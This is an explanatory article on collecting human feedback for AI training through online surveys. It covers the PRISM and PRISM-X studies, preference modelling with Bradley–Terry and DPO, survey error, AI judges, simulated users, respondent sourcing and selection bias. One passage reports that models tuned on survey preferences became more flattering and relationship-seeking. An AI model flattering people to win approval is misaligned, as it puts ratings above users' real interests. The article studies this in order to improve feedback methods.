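# Online surveys as a source of human feedback for training AI systems

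## What survey feedback is and how it becomes training data

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. This makes it fluent but does not settle how it should behave, such as how long its answers should be, when it should refuse, or whether it should take a side on abortion. Developers address much of this in a later stage of training, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which they adjust the model towards responses that people judge to be better. RLHF requires many thousands of judgements, and one way to collect them is to survey people online.

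Survey feedback consists of judgements about AI behaviour that a developer collects through online surveys, as choices, ratings or written answers. A respondent answers such a survey according to their own tastes and convictions. A labeller is someone a company hires and trains to judge model outputs by a written guideline. The difference lies more in the task than in the person, since the same worker could do both on the same website.

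According to Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, professional labellers produce the datasets for the most popular language models, working from long documents that spell out corner cases and priorities. Academic work has relied on less formal labour. Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023) reviewed 95 papers in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* and found that almost all the recent ones used crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. At least 13 papers relied on their own authors for part of the work.

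Two further sources come from products already in use. A thumbs-up button records that one user liked one response, but not how it compares with an alternative, and usually not why the user liked it. Usage logs record what people did, so the developer has to infer what they thought. A long conversation may mean that the user was interested or that the first few answers were wrong. Both sources are cheap and plentiful, but they cover only people who use the product, while a survey can also reach people who don't. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patient whose doctor takes notes with a language model. The model's mistakes matter to the patient, who never uses it directly and so leaves no ratings or logs.

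### One survey in detail: PRISM

Companies publish little about how they collect preference data. Lambert notes that, as of 2026, no open model had been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. An academic project is therefore a better example. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries through Prolific, a website where people sign up to take part in paid studies. Participants took part between 22 November and 22 December 2023, spent 70 minutes on average and were paid £9 an hour.

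Respondents first completed a profile survey about their use of language models and personal details such as age, education and religion. They described their own values in a few lines. Then, given a prompt that began "Imagine you are instructing an AI language model how to behave," they wrote a short description of how an AI should behave, which the researchers called a constitution. Finally, they used sliders to show how far they agreed that various qualities mattered. Average agreement was between 86 and 89 out of 100 for factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness. It was 54 for whether a model should reflect their values, and answers to that question varied widely.

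In the next stage, the researchers asked each respondent to have six conversations with the models: two about anything, two about something important to them, and two about something that people in their community would argue over. The respondent wrote an opening message, saw up to four responses, each from a different model in a pool of 21, and rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100 but hid the number so that respondents would not anchor on it or try to match earlier scores. The highest-rated model continued the conversation, with ties broken at random. After that, the respondent rated two responses at a time, both from that model.

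Kirk and colleagues told the models to keep to 50 words or fewer, because people's ratings depend on length as well as content. They gave raters no guideline on what a good response looks like, because they wanted to record disagreement. A company briefing labellers would give one. The researchers collected 8,011 conversations and 68,371 ratings, each tied to a profile. The 2023 models are long out of date, but the ratings are still used. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a newer model on them in *PRISM-X*.

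### From ratings to comparisons

Most training methods use preference comparisons rather than using ratings directly. Each comparison records that one person preferred one response to another for the same prompt. Suppose a respondent sets four sliders on one screen to 80, 65, 65 and 30. The four responses make six pairs. The response rated 80 ranks above the other three, and each response rated 65 ranks above the one rated 30. The two rated 65 tie, so the screen yields five strict comparisons.

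Researchers choose how close two scores must be to count as a tie. When Kirk and colleagues ranked the models, they set a tie threshold of 5 so that a slight difference in slider position would not decide a comparison. All five comparisons above still count under that rule. A respondent who gave scores of 80, 78, 77 and 30 would provide only three comparisons that count.

By the same arithmetic, the whole of PRISM holds at most about 67,000 comparisons. Each opening message gives six and each later turn gives one, minus ties and cases where a model failed to respond. That total overstates the amount of independent evidence, because a respondent who misread the prompt, or simply disliked the response that got 30, affects several pairs at once. Lambert (2025) describes the usual remedy, which is to average the pairs from one prompt together instead of shuffling them into the data as separate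 observations. This matters more when respondents rank longer lists. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, had labellers rank between four and nine responses at a time, and nine responses make 36 pairs.

Converting ratings into pairwise preferences discards information. Ratings of 80 and 65 produce the same record as ratings of 80 and 30, though the respondent saw a much wider gap in the second pair. Lambert reports that even when labellers mark the strength of a preference on an eight-point scale, developers have reduced the answer to a win or loss before training. The conversion also discards how good the responses were overall, so a 12 that beats a 5 looks the same as a 95 that beats an 88. In *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2025) found the effects of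 this loss in a widely used dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Both responses in some pairs gave harmful advice, and labellers who had no "both are bad" option had to pick one more or less at random.

Ratings are still worth collecting because, as Kirk and colleagues point out, researchers can convert ratings into rankings but can't recover ratings from rankings. A developer who keeps the slider scores can later drop pairs in which both responses scored badly. Ratings are noisier, though, because placing four sliders takes more thought than picking a winner, and one person's 65 may be another's 80. Comparing only responses rated by the same person removes the second problem, which is a fair reason to convert ratings into rankings despite the lost information.

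### From comparisons to a trained model

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the standard way of turning comparisons into scores in 1952. Give every response a score r, and let the chance that people prefer A to B depend only on the gap between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B)

The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), converts any number x to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%. The gap between two scores can be recovered from a percentage by taking the natural logarithm of the odds. If 70% of people prefer A, the gap is ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85. A 90% preference corresponds to a gap of about 2.2. Only the gap matters, so scores of 3.85 and 3 give the same prediction as 0.85 and 0.

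Under the model, if 70% prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C, the two score gaps add up to 1.69, so 84% must prefer A to C. Real preferences don't have to follow this pattern. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* notes that people's preferences drift, depend on framing, are sometimes circular, and mix many qualities that the score reduces to one number. The 70% figure is also ambiguous. It could describe a population in which everyone wavers, or one in which 70% firmly want A and 30% firmly want B, and both produce a gap of 0.85. The difference hardly matters for a question about recipes, but it matters a great deal for one about abortion.

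Nor does anyone observe the 70% directly. PRISM respondents wrote their own opening messages, so most pairs of responses came before one person, once. Something has to generalise from similar prompts and similar responses, and that is the job of a reward model, a model that developers train on preference comparisons to score responses as people would. It is usually a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. For each comparison, training tries to make this quantity small:

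loss = −log sigmoid(s_chosen − s_rejected)

Here s is the reward model's score. The loss is 0.36 if the chosen response scores 0.85 higher than the rejected one, and 1.20 if it scores 0.85 lower. Across 100 similar comparisons that split 70 to 30, the average loss is lowest when the preferred response scores 0.85 higher, so training recovers the Bradley–Terry score without anyone calculating a percentage. The developer then has the language model write new responses, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the language model towards higher scores. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, because the reward model is accurate only for text similar to its training data.

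*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to do without the separate reward model. Its method, DPO, trains the language model directly on the comparisons. The loss is the same, but s is now calculated by dividing the model's current probability of producing the response by its probability before training, taking the logarithm, and multiplying by a constant, β, that controls how far the model may drift. This works because, under the penalty, each reward has one best language model, whose probabilities determine the reward up to a term that depends only on the prompt. That term is the same for two responses to the same prompt, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

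Each DPO step makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, giving the most weight to pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could badly degrade the model's output. In their experiments, DPO matched or beat the older method on the tasks they tried, with models of up to 6 billion parameters (small by today's standards).

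Neither route takes into account where a comparison came from. Unless the developer intervenes before training, a random click carries the same weight as a considered choice, and a very unusual user's answer counts as much as a typical user's.

### Who answers, and what they answer

Survey researchers have studied for decades how such data go wrong. *Bit by Bit*, Matthew Salganik's textbook on social research, divides the errors into problems of who you talk to and what you learn from them, in a section titled *The total survey error framework*. The first group leads to selection bias, where the people who answer differ from the population on the thing measured, and the second to response bias, where an answer differs from what the person thinks or did. PRISM offers an example of nearly every kind of survey error.

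| Error | What goes wrong | Where it could enter PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The list of people to ask leaves some of the population out | Only English speakers on Prolific could take part |
| Sampling | The people picked from the list differ from the rest of it | Quotas by country and region decided who got a place |
| Nonresponse | Some of those asked decline | People without 70 minutes to spare may have passed it over |
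| Wording | Respondents read a question differently from its author | "Terrible" and "Perfect" have no fixed meaning |
| Memory | Respondents forget | Little risk for ratings of text on the screen, more for how often they use AI |
| Effort | Respondents take shortcuts | Four sliders per opening message, over six conversations |
| Honesty | Respondents disguise or invent answers | The researchers had to discourage answers written by a chatbot |

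The classic warning about the first family is a 1936 magazine poll, which *Bit by Bit* describes in *Representation*. The *Literary Digest* posted ballots to 10 million Americans, taking most of the names from telephone directories and car registrations, and got 2.4 million back. The returned ballots pointed to a win for Alf Landon, but Franklin Roosevelt won in a landslide. There was no sampling error, because the magazine had written to everyone on its list. But people with telephones and cars were richer than other voters and more likely to support Landon, and among those who received a ballot, Landon's supporters were more likely to return it. A larger sample reduces random error but does not reduce bias. Similarly, collecting more comparisons from the same sort of respondent will make a reward model's scores more stable without moving them towards the preferences of people who never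 answered.

The best protection against an unrepresentative sample is a probability sample, in which researchers draw people at random from a list covering most of the population, with known chances of selection. PRISM used an opt-in sample of volunteers, even for its British and American groups, which the researchers matched to the census on age, gender and ethnicity. Matching on those traits does not correct for other ways volunteers may differ from the population, such as enthusiasm for technology.

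Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) argue in *Position: Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data* that lessons from survey research also apply when the aim is to train a model rather than publish a percentage. They acknowledge that a survey asks many questions once to estimate something about a population, while a labelling job repeats one question over thousands of items so that a model can predict the answer for new ones. But both need accurate answers from the right range of people. Selection bias appears, they write, whenever people's inclination to take part is correlated with their inclination to give a certain answer. For example, a keen cyclist is more likely to sign up to label photographs of cars blocking bike lanes, and also more likely to see a violation in them. They expect RLHF to be especially exposed to this bias because it collects opinions.

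Some of the evidence comes from an experiment in which random groups of labellers saw different layouts of the same tweet-labelling task. According to the summary in *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026), the share of tweets marked as offensive ranged from 52% to 59% across five layouts, and the accuracy of the resulting models varied by two or three percentage points. That is a modest effect on the models, but only the screen layout had changed. Other studies cited in the 2024 paper found that models trained on women's labels make different predictions from models trained on men's. Much of the rest of that paper consists of ideas carried over from surveys, which it presents as hypotheses.

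Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter concede much of the objection that training data need not represent the population. Developers often collect extra examples of rare cases on purpose, and for specialist tasks expertise matters more than representativeness. This seems right for spotting tumours or checking code. The objection is much weaker for the questions in PRISM, because no expert can say which response a Kenyan Catholic or a Danish atheist ought to prefer. Survey feedback also hardly needs an analogy with surveys, because it is itself collected by survey.

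The idea of a true answer carries over least well. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) splits the error in a label into parts due to the difficulty of the item, the labeller's lasting habits, and passing conditions such as tiredness. This works when an item has one correct label. For subjective tasks, the paper allows each person their own true answer, so a difference between two people may not be an error. If 70% of respondents prefer response A, some of the other 30% may have been careless, and the rest prefer B.

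## When survey feedback is worth collecting

A developer who needs judgements about model responses can survey people, pay trained labellers, or give the work to another language model. That model can act as an AI judge, which compares or scores responses by written criteria, or as a simulated user, which reads a description of a person and answers as that person might. Both cost much less than human feedback. The choice of source depends mainly on the question the developer wants answered.

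| Question | Usual best source | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Is this answer too long or too formal? | Survey respondents | The developer wants to know their taste |
| Should the model take a side on abortion? | Survey respondents | People disagree, and no expert can settle it for them |
| Did the explanation make sense to you? | Survey respondents | Only the reader knows |
| Does the response follow the company's refusal policy? | Trained labellers, then AI judges | The policy gives the answer, if someone applies it consistently |
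| Is the summary faithful to the article? | Trained labellers or AI judges | Checking takes careful reading |
| Does the code work? | Automated tests | Running it settles the matter |
| Is this dose safe for a child? | Specialists | A respondent can't check |

### Questions with a right answer

Someone who asks a chatbot whether two medicines interact usually doesn't know, so if they see two conflicting answers, they can judge them by little except how fluent and confident each one sounds.

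Untrained raters can also make the same mistakes as each other when checking takes only careful reading. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared how three experts and five crowdworkers had rated the same 1,600 machine-written news summaries. The two groups' average scores for consistency, meaning faithfulness to the article, were almost uncorrelated (0.006). Each crowdworker's scores had a correlation of about 0.63 with the average of the other four, so they were not clicking at random. But their scores varied with the article, not with which of 16 systems had written the summary. An AI judge's scores had a correlation of 0.605 with the experts' scores and 0.025 with the crowdworkers'.

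Narayanan does not identify the cause of the gap. The experts rated twice, and the second time they could see one another's first scores, so the procedure may explain some of it. Still, agreement among respondents is poor evidence that they judged what the developer asked about.

On matters of taste, developers often need to learn how people disagree. Yeh and colleagues re-examined a sample of Anthropic's preference data and traced 94% of their own annotators' disagreements to subjective questions, different criteria, or different thresholds for the same criterion. A written guideline would remove much of that disagreement, which helps developers who already know how the model should behave but hides the answer from those who are trying to find out.

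### What survey preferences added in PRISM-X

PRISM-X, published in May 2026, tested whether people prefer a model trained on their survey feedback. In September 2025, Kirk and colleagues brought back 530 of the people who had rated models for PRISM two years earlier. They came originally from 52 countries and lived in 32. Each compared four models without knowing which was which:

- The generic model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta, with no further training.
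- The pooled model was the same model after DPO training on all the PRISM ratings together.
- The individual model learned from the same ratings, but also learned a short numerical code for each respondent, so that it could answer each of them differently.
- The prompted model was a Llama model that received a written description of the respondent. The description gave either their demographic details or a summary of their preferences, and half of the respondents got a larger, 70-billion-parameter version.

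Respondents had four rounds of conversation, three on PRISM's themes and one on their emotional wellbeing. In each round they wrote an opening message and chose the best of four responses. They then talked to all four models for at least two minutes, ranked and rated them, and stated the most they would hypothetically pay for a weekly subscription to each.

| Model | Chosen on first response | Odds of ranking first after the conversation (generic = 1) | Rating out of 100, relative to generic | Weekly price, relative to generic |
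|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 31.8% | 1.7 | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | 1.6 | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Generic | 22.0% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Prompted | 17.7% | 0.8 | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

On the first response, the odds of choosing the individual model were 1.46 times those of choosing the generic one, and the odds for the pooled model were 1.31 times. At those odds, the individual model would be chosen over the generic model about 59% of the time, and the pooled model about 57%. The gain is modest, but it came from two-year-old ratings of models that were already obsolete, and it also held on the new theme, emotional wellbeing.

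Tuning to the individual added little. The individual model's ratings were 1.5 points higher than the pooled model's, and the difference in final rankings was small enough to be due to chance. Most developers can therefore train on ratings from a sample of their users. The evidence is weaker for people who gave no ratings, because everyone who judged the pooled model had also contributed to its training data. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the model may already have fitted these people's usual topics and style.

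The prompted model's last place is weaker evidence against prompting than it seems. Its replies were the shortest, which accounts for much of its poor result, and Kirk and colleagues expect prompting to work better with the strongest models.

Length also helped the two tuned models. Their first responses averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the generic model, and each extra 100 characters raised a response's odds of being chosen by 57%. After adjustment for length, the individual model kept a significant lead over the generic one, but much of the pooled model's advantage disappeared.

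An automatic grader, GPT-5.4, scored the conversations for other traits on scales from 1 to 10. The tuned models scored 0.50 higher for flattery (unearned praise and too much agreement), 0.63 higher for relationship-seeking (behaving like a friend rather than a tool), and 0.46 higher for specificity. Respondents gave higher ratings to conversations that scored higher on any of these traits. With length and the other traits held constant, an extra point of specificity was associated with ratings 4.9 points higher, and an extra point of flattery with ratings 2.3 points higher.

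Training on the same survey made the models more concrete and more flattering. Flattery was the fault that led OpenAI to withdraw a ChatGPT update in April 2025. A preference survey measures what people like at the time. To find out whether a response served them well, the developer has to ask a separate question or use another source.

### What a judgement costs

Kirk and colleagues paid £12 an hour, and the experiment took 52 minutes on average, so each respondent earned about £10.40. For 530 people that comes to about £5,500, or 8 pence for each of 67,821 judgements. This excludes platform fees, engineering and the cost of running the models.

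The figure of 8 pence per judgement makes the feedback look cheaper than it was, because each respondent gave about 128 judgements, many of them about the same four conversations. Counting only the choice after each opening message leaves at most 2,120 judgements, at about £2.60 each. Those choices are the cleanest data in the study, because all four models were answering the same message.

The ratings that trained the models cost more. PRISM paid 1,500 respondents £9 an hour for 70 minutes each, which comes to about £15,750, or 23 pence a rating. A million ratings at that price would cost £230,000. An academic team or a small company can therefore afford a useful survey, but has good reason to look for substitutes when it needs a large amount of feedback.

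### Can an AI judge stand in?

*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reviews the research on AI judges and concludes that well-prompted judges agree with people at least as well as people agree with each other, even in subjective domains. In one of its examples, GPT-4 matched the human consensus more often than individual raters did.

But a judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other by ignoring minority preferences. Suppose 70% of people prefer response A to response B. Two people picked at random will agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A judge that always picks A will agree with a random person 70% of the time, but its verdicts won't show that 30% of people prefer B. A reward model trained on the survey answers would learn a score gap of 0.85 between the responses. If it were trained on the judge's verdicts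 instead, the gap would widen for as long as training continued, because A would win every comparison.

Direct comparisons suggest that judges do best when the criteria are explicit:

- *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) tested five judges on answers to questions about culture. On general task quality, their agreement with people reached 88% of the level between people. On two subjective criteria it reached only 58% and 66%.
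- In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), a model could replace one human rater on 91 of 103 criteria for marking students' answers. This is a generous count, because a criterion qualified if any one of many combinations of model and prompt succeeded.
- *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) measured agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect. GPT-5.4 scored 0.48 against the majority of human raters and its successor, GPT-5.5, scored 0.59. Experts scored 0.72 with each other.

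The rise from 0.48 to 0.59 in a single model generation means that any fixed verdict on AI judges will date quickly. A developer does better to test the current judge on the task in hand. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, provide a procedure that suits surveys, because it doesn't need the same people to answer every question:

1. Collect at least three human answers for each item, and one from the judge.
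2. Draw a random sample of the items, with repeats allowed, and pick the same number of human answers for each.
3. Measure how well the human answers agree, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.
4. Swap one human answer per item for the judge's and measure again.
5. Repeat many times. The judge passes if, in at least 95% of the draws, the swap raises disagreement by less than a tenth.

For instance, if agreement among people is 0.40, disagreement is 0.60. With the judge included, disagreement may rise to 0.66, so agreement may fall to 0.34. About 100 items are often enough. They require about 300 human answers, which would cost £69 at PRISM's price per rating.

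Omar and colleagues ran the test on 18 models and 20 datasets. Judges passed in 35% of 201 model-dataset pairings, and in 47% when each used its best prompt. The result depended heavily on the dataset. They advise against using the test when agreement among people is below 0.2, because there is too little shared opinion for a judge to reproduce. They also warn that a judge can pass overall while misrepresenting a smaller group, and suggest running the test within each group, which is the version that matters on contested questions.

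### Can a simulated user stand in?

Kirk and colleagues repeated PRISM-X with GPT-4o simulating each respondent from that person's PRISM profile. The simulated user ranked the models after reading the real person's conversations in one version, and after holding its own conversations in the other.

Both versions came close to the overall result, with a correlation of 0.98 or higher between simulated and human scores for the models. But this is an easy test with only four models, and the simulated users who read the real conversations still put the top two in the wrong order.

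Simulated users did much worse on single judgements. Those that read the real conversations picked the person's favourite 40.1% of the time, and those that held their own conversations picked it 32.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A realistic ceiling is 68.8%, which is how often people's own ratings and rankings from the same round agreed on the favourite.

Simulated users who held their own conversations favored the model listed first. They ranked it best 44.9% of the time and the last one 7.2%, although the order was random. People ranked the first model best 24.1% of the time and the last one 28.6%. The simulated users also preferred to talk about topics like remote work and universal basic income. Only real people brought up abortion or Israel and Palestine, so a developer relying on simulation would have collected no preferences on some of the most divisive subjects.

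Models newer than GPT-4o have the same difficulty when given only a person's demographics. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) compared four models with a lookup table that gives the most common answer among real people of the same age, sex, education and so on. On American social attitudes, the table predicted 58.9% of individual answers correctly, and the best model tied with it. On a survey of values in 63 countries, the table got 38.8% right and the best model got 27.7%.

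AI models can predict a person's survey answers much more accurately when they have rich information about that person. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. In the revised version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 then predicted their answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes.

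| Method | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Always give the sample's commonest answer | 59.3% |
| Opus 5.5 with demographic details | 60.4% |
| Opus 5.5 with the interview | 69.4% |
| Opus 5.5 with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same people, asked again two weeks later | 79.5% |

The fullest version of the simulation closes two-thirds of the gap between the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer and the consistency of people's own answers. This is a strong result, but it took more time with each person than PRISM did. The extra information also did not improve predictions of how people would play games for real money. This kind of simulation can extend a survey to questions that the respondents never saw, but someone still has to carry out the survey.

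A population's overall answers are easier to simulate than an individual's. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), Opus 5.5 was given a few examples and estimated how groups of Europeans had answered new questions. On average, about 3% of its simulated answers would have had to change to match the real distribution. Older models did worse. *Synthetic social data* (2025) found that in over 86% of cases, the average answer of 16 real people was closer to the population's average than six models' answers were. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) offers a formal way to calculate how many human respondents a given model is equivalent to on a given set of questions.

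Even when simulated answers get the totals right, they may get the differences between groups wrong. Chen and colleagues found that political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in simulated answers. Larger models exaggerated the effect of politics at least as much as small ones. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) built 14,000 simulated respondents from real participants in a European survey and found that their answers varied along about five independent dimensions, compared with nearly ten for the real participants. Running the simulation again barely restored the missing variety. A developer who trained on such answers would teach the model to treat conservatives, or Catholics, as far more alike than they are.

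A safer use of simulated users is to test the questions before the survey begins. The system in *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) creates 50 simulated respondents and shows their reasoning, so researchers can spot questions that different groups may read differently. Real people then answer the corrected questionnaire.

### Fitting a model to a few respondents

A more ambitious plan is to survey a small number of people, train a model on their answers, and use its predictions in place of everyone else's answers. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) tested this with 267 Brazilians who had chosen between pairs of policies from the 2022 presidential election. After training on half of the participants, the four most accurate models correctly predicted 69% to 77% of the other half's choices. They were usually more accurate than assuming that people always pick their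 own candidate's policies.

Model predictions helped more when the sample was small. The answers of a random 5% of participants, about 13 people, accounted for roughly 30% of the variation in how popular the policies were with the whole group. Adding a model's predictions for about 50 more people raised this to 75%. But 13 people provide only about a dozen comparisons for each of the 67 policies, so almost any sensible extra information would help. With a sample of 67 people, the model added only 7 to 10 percentage points. Increasing the sample from 13 to 67 would cost about £560 at PRISM-X's rate of pay and would provide real answers instead of predictions. The models, which date from 2023 and 2024, were also more accurate for liberals and graduates than for other people, so their predictions would have repeated some of the bias that a good sample is meant to remove.

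*AlignSurvey* (Lin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) worked on a larger scale, training three small models on about 400,000 survey records and 44,000 interview passages, and then on answers to the questionnaires they would be tested on. These models predicted 51% to 67% of individual answers correctly, depending on the survey, compared with 36% to 54% for the best general-purpose model on each survey. Predictions of whole groups' answers improved even more.

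Most of the gain depended on training with real answers to the same questionnaire. When Lin and colleagues left out that stage, accuracy on their own survey fell from about 55% to about 35%. The individual-answer task alone had 54,180 training examples, so the method helps developers get more from a large survey but is of little use to those who want to avoid running one. Lin and colleagues compared their models only with other language models, and Chen and colleagues' results suggest that a simple demographic table would have been harder to beat.

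### A decision rule

1. If a test, a reference work or a specialist can settle the question, use that and leave respondents out of it.
2. If company policy settles it, write the policy down and give it to trained labellers. Hand the work to an AI judge once the judge passes a replacement test.
3. If the answer depends on taste, values or experience, run a survey. Start with about 100 items and at least three respondents for each, with more where the views of particular groups matter.
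4. Test an AI judge on those answers, overall and within each group. Use it for bulk work where it passes, and keep asking people where it fails.
5. Use simulated users to try out a questionnaire or to screen out clearly inferior models, but not to find out how individuals or groups differ.

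## Choosing respondents and measuring selection bias

Before looking for respondents, a developer has to choose a target population, the group whose preferences the survey should measure. For a question about the product, such as whether its answers are too long, this is usually the current users. For a question like whether a model should take a side on abortion, all adults are a better choice, because a widely used model can influence debate among people who never use it. Other systems mainly affect people who don't use them, such as patients whose doctors take notes with a language model.

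Choosing whether to survey users or all adults can reverse a result. Suppose a third of adults use a chatbot, and 60% of them want it to be chattier, compared with 40% of other adults. A survey of users would find a majority in favor, but a survey of all adults would find 53% against. Both results are correct, and the developer can't use statistics to decide which one to train on.

The target population should be defined precisely enough that its members can be counted, for example as "people over 18 in Britain who sent at least one message last month". The definition must also specify whether people are weighted equally or in proportion to their use, since a few heavy users may account for most of the conversations.

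### Where respondents come from

To build a probability panel, a company draws home addresses or phone numbers at random, invites people to join, and later sends the members surveys online. *Data Quality in Estimates from Probability-Based Online Panels* (Ivanovska, Bosnjak and Vehovar, 2026) notes that many official and academic surveys have adopted such panels because opt-in samples often give poorer estimates. But the word "probability" applies only to the invitation. *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* (Pew Research Center, 2023) points out that the company knows the chance of selecting an address but not the chance that the person there will join.

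Enns and Marshall (2026), in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic*, put overall response rates for the most rigorous American probability surveys at 1.6% to 3.4%. Probability panels are also much smaller than opt-in panels, so a developer who wants to hear from users of one coding tool may find only a handful.

An opt-in panel consists of volunteers. In the *AAPOR Report on Online Panels*, written for the American Association for Public Opinion Research, Baker, Blumberg and colleagues (2010) describe how people join after seeing adverts that offer money, a say in new products and the fun of taking surveys. They calculated that even a panel of 3 million Americans held only about 2% of the country's adult internet users.

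Many opt-in surveys add quotas. For example, a survey might admit 120 women over 65 and then turn away any more. Quotas control the mix of only the traits they cover, and the sample's other traits depend on who responds first. Quotas also rely on what people say about themselves, so anyone who wants the fee has a reason to falsely claim to belong to a group whose quota isn't full.

Marketplaces resell respondents from many panels. Mercer (2026) analysed a typical case in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, in which Pew Research Center got 11,114 respondents from CloudResearch, which had sourced them from Cint's Lucid Marketplace. The buyer often can't tell how the original panels found their members. Langer (2026) reports in *Opt-in Online Research* that one provider said it recruited "by invitation" and, when he pressed, explained that the invitation was a banner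 advert on social media.

Vendors may also use a router, software that asks each volunteer a few questions and sends them to a survey they seem to qualify for. According to Jerit and Barabas (2023), opt-in panels therefore have no single sampling method. Langer gives the example of a router that asks about beer first, chewing gum second and voting third. Beer drinkers go to a beer survey and gum chewers to a gum survey, so the political survey gets voters who neither drink beer nor chew gum. If a router first sent people who use AI at work to another client's survey, a later survey about chatbots could miss them without the developer knowing.

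A survey link posted openly on a forum or in a newsletter has no list of invitees. Researchers don't know how many people saw the link, so they can't calculate a response rate. The same person can also answer more than once unless the software prevents it.

| Source | Indication of cost | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Probability panel | Over $15,000 for even a short survey in 2014 | The 97 or so in every 100 who don't take part, and very small groups |
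| Opt-in panel | About $2 per good respondent | People who don't take surveys for money |
| Opt-in panel with quotas | More, if scarce groups are slow to fill | The same people, though the sample looks more like the population |
| Marketplace or reseller | $8.17 per good respondent in one case | The same people, and anyone a router has sent elsewhere |
| Open link | No fee | Everyone outside the circles where it spreads |

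*Data quality in online human-subjects research* compared sources of opt-in respondents by dividing what each source charged by the number of people who answered carefully. Each careful respondent cost $1.90 on Prolific, $2.00 on CloudResearch, $4.36 on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and $8.17 through the survey company Qualtrics. Longer tasks cost more. PRISM's 70-minute task cost £10.50 a person before fees.

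Vendors of the same type also differ considerably. When Pew gave nine opt-in samples the same questionnaire for *Assessing the accuracy of online nonprobability surveys*, the best sample was off by an average of 5.8 percentage points and the second best by 7.2. Langer quotes a 2026 comparison by Gordon and colleagues in which companies that used their own panels provided better data than marketplaces on nearly every measure.

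### How a small imbalance becomes a large error

*Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) gives an exact formula for the error in a survey average. Let R be 1 for each member of the population who answers and 0 for everyone else. Let Y be the answer each person gives, or would have given, and let f be the share of the population that answers.

1. The average among respondents is the total of their answers divided by their number. Dividing both by the size of the population turns this into mean(R × Y) / f.
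2. The error is that figure minus the true average, mean(Y). Putting both over f gives (mean(R × Y) − f × mean(Y)) / f.
3. Since f is the mean of R, the top line is the covariance of R and Y, which measures how far the two rise and fall together. A covariance equals the correlation, ρ, times the two standard deviations.
4. R is always 0 or 1, so its standard deviation is sqrt(f(1 − f)). Dividing that by f leaves sqrt((1 − f) / f).

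The result is Meng's identity, where σ is the standard deviation of the answers:

error = ρ × sqrt((1 − f) / f) × σ

The error depends on how strongly people's likelihood of responding is correlated with their answers, how small a share of the population responded, and how much answers vary across the population.

Suppose a company has 100 million users, exactly half of whom prefer response A to response B. A million of them answer a survey, so f is 0.01. For a yes/no question with an even split, σ is 0.5. If the correlation between answering and preferring A is 0.005, the error is:

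0.005 × sqrt(0.99 / 0.01) × 0.5 = 0.025

Suppose users are evenly split between A and B, but 1.05% of those who prefer A answer a survey and only 0.95% of those who prefer B do. The survey will find that 52.5% prefer A. With a million answers, the usual margin of error is 0.1 percentage points, so the survey will seem to prove that A is more popular.

The effective sample size shows how little the million answers are worth. A simple random sample of n people has a typical error of σ / sqrt(n). Setting this equal to the error above and solving for n gives:

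effective sample size = f / ((1 − f) × ρ²) = 0.01 / (0.99 × 0.000025) ≈ 404

So a random sample of 404 people, all of whom answered, would have been just as accurate. Meng found a correlation of about this size in a large survey on the 2016 American election. Donald Trump's voters were slightly less likely than others to report their choice in the survey.

Collecting another million answers in the same way won't help. The two response rates would double to 2.1% and 1.9%, and the estimate would still be 52.5%. The correlation would rise with the response rates, from 0.005 to about 0.007, which cancels the benefit of the larger sample. Better recruitment does help, because halving the correlation at a given sample size quadruples the effective sample size.

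For a company with only 10,000 users, the same response rates would bring in 100 answers. The selection bias would still be 2.5 points, which is smaller than the random error of 5 points. Selection bias becomes the main problem as the survey grows.

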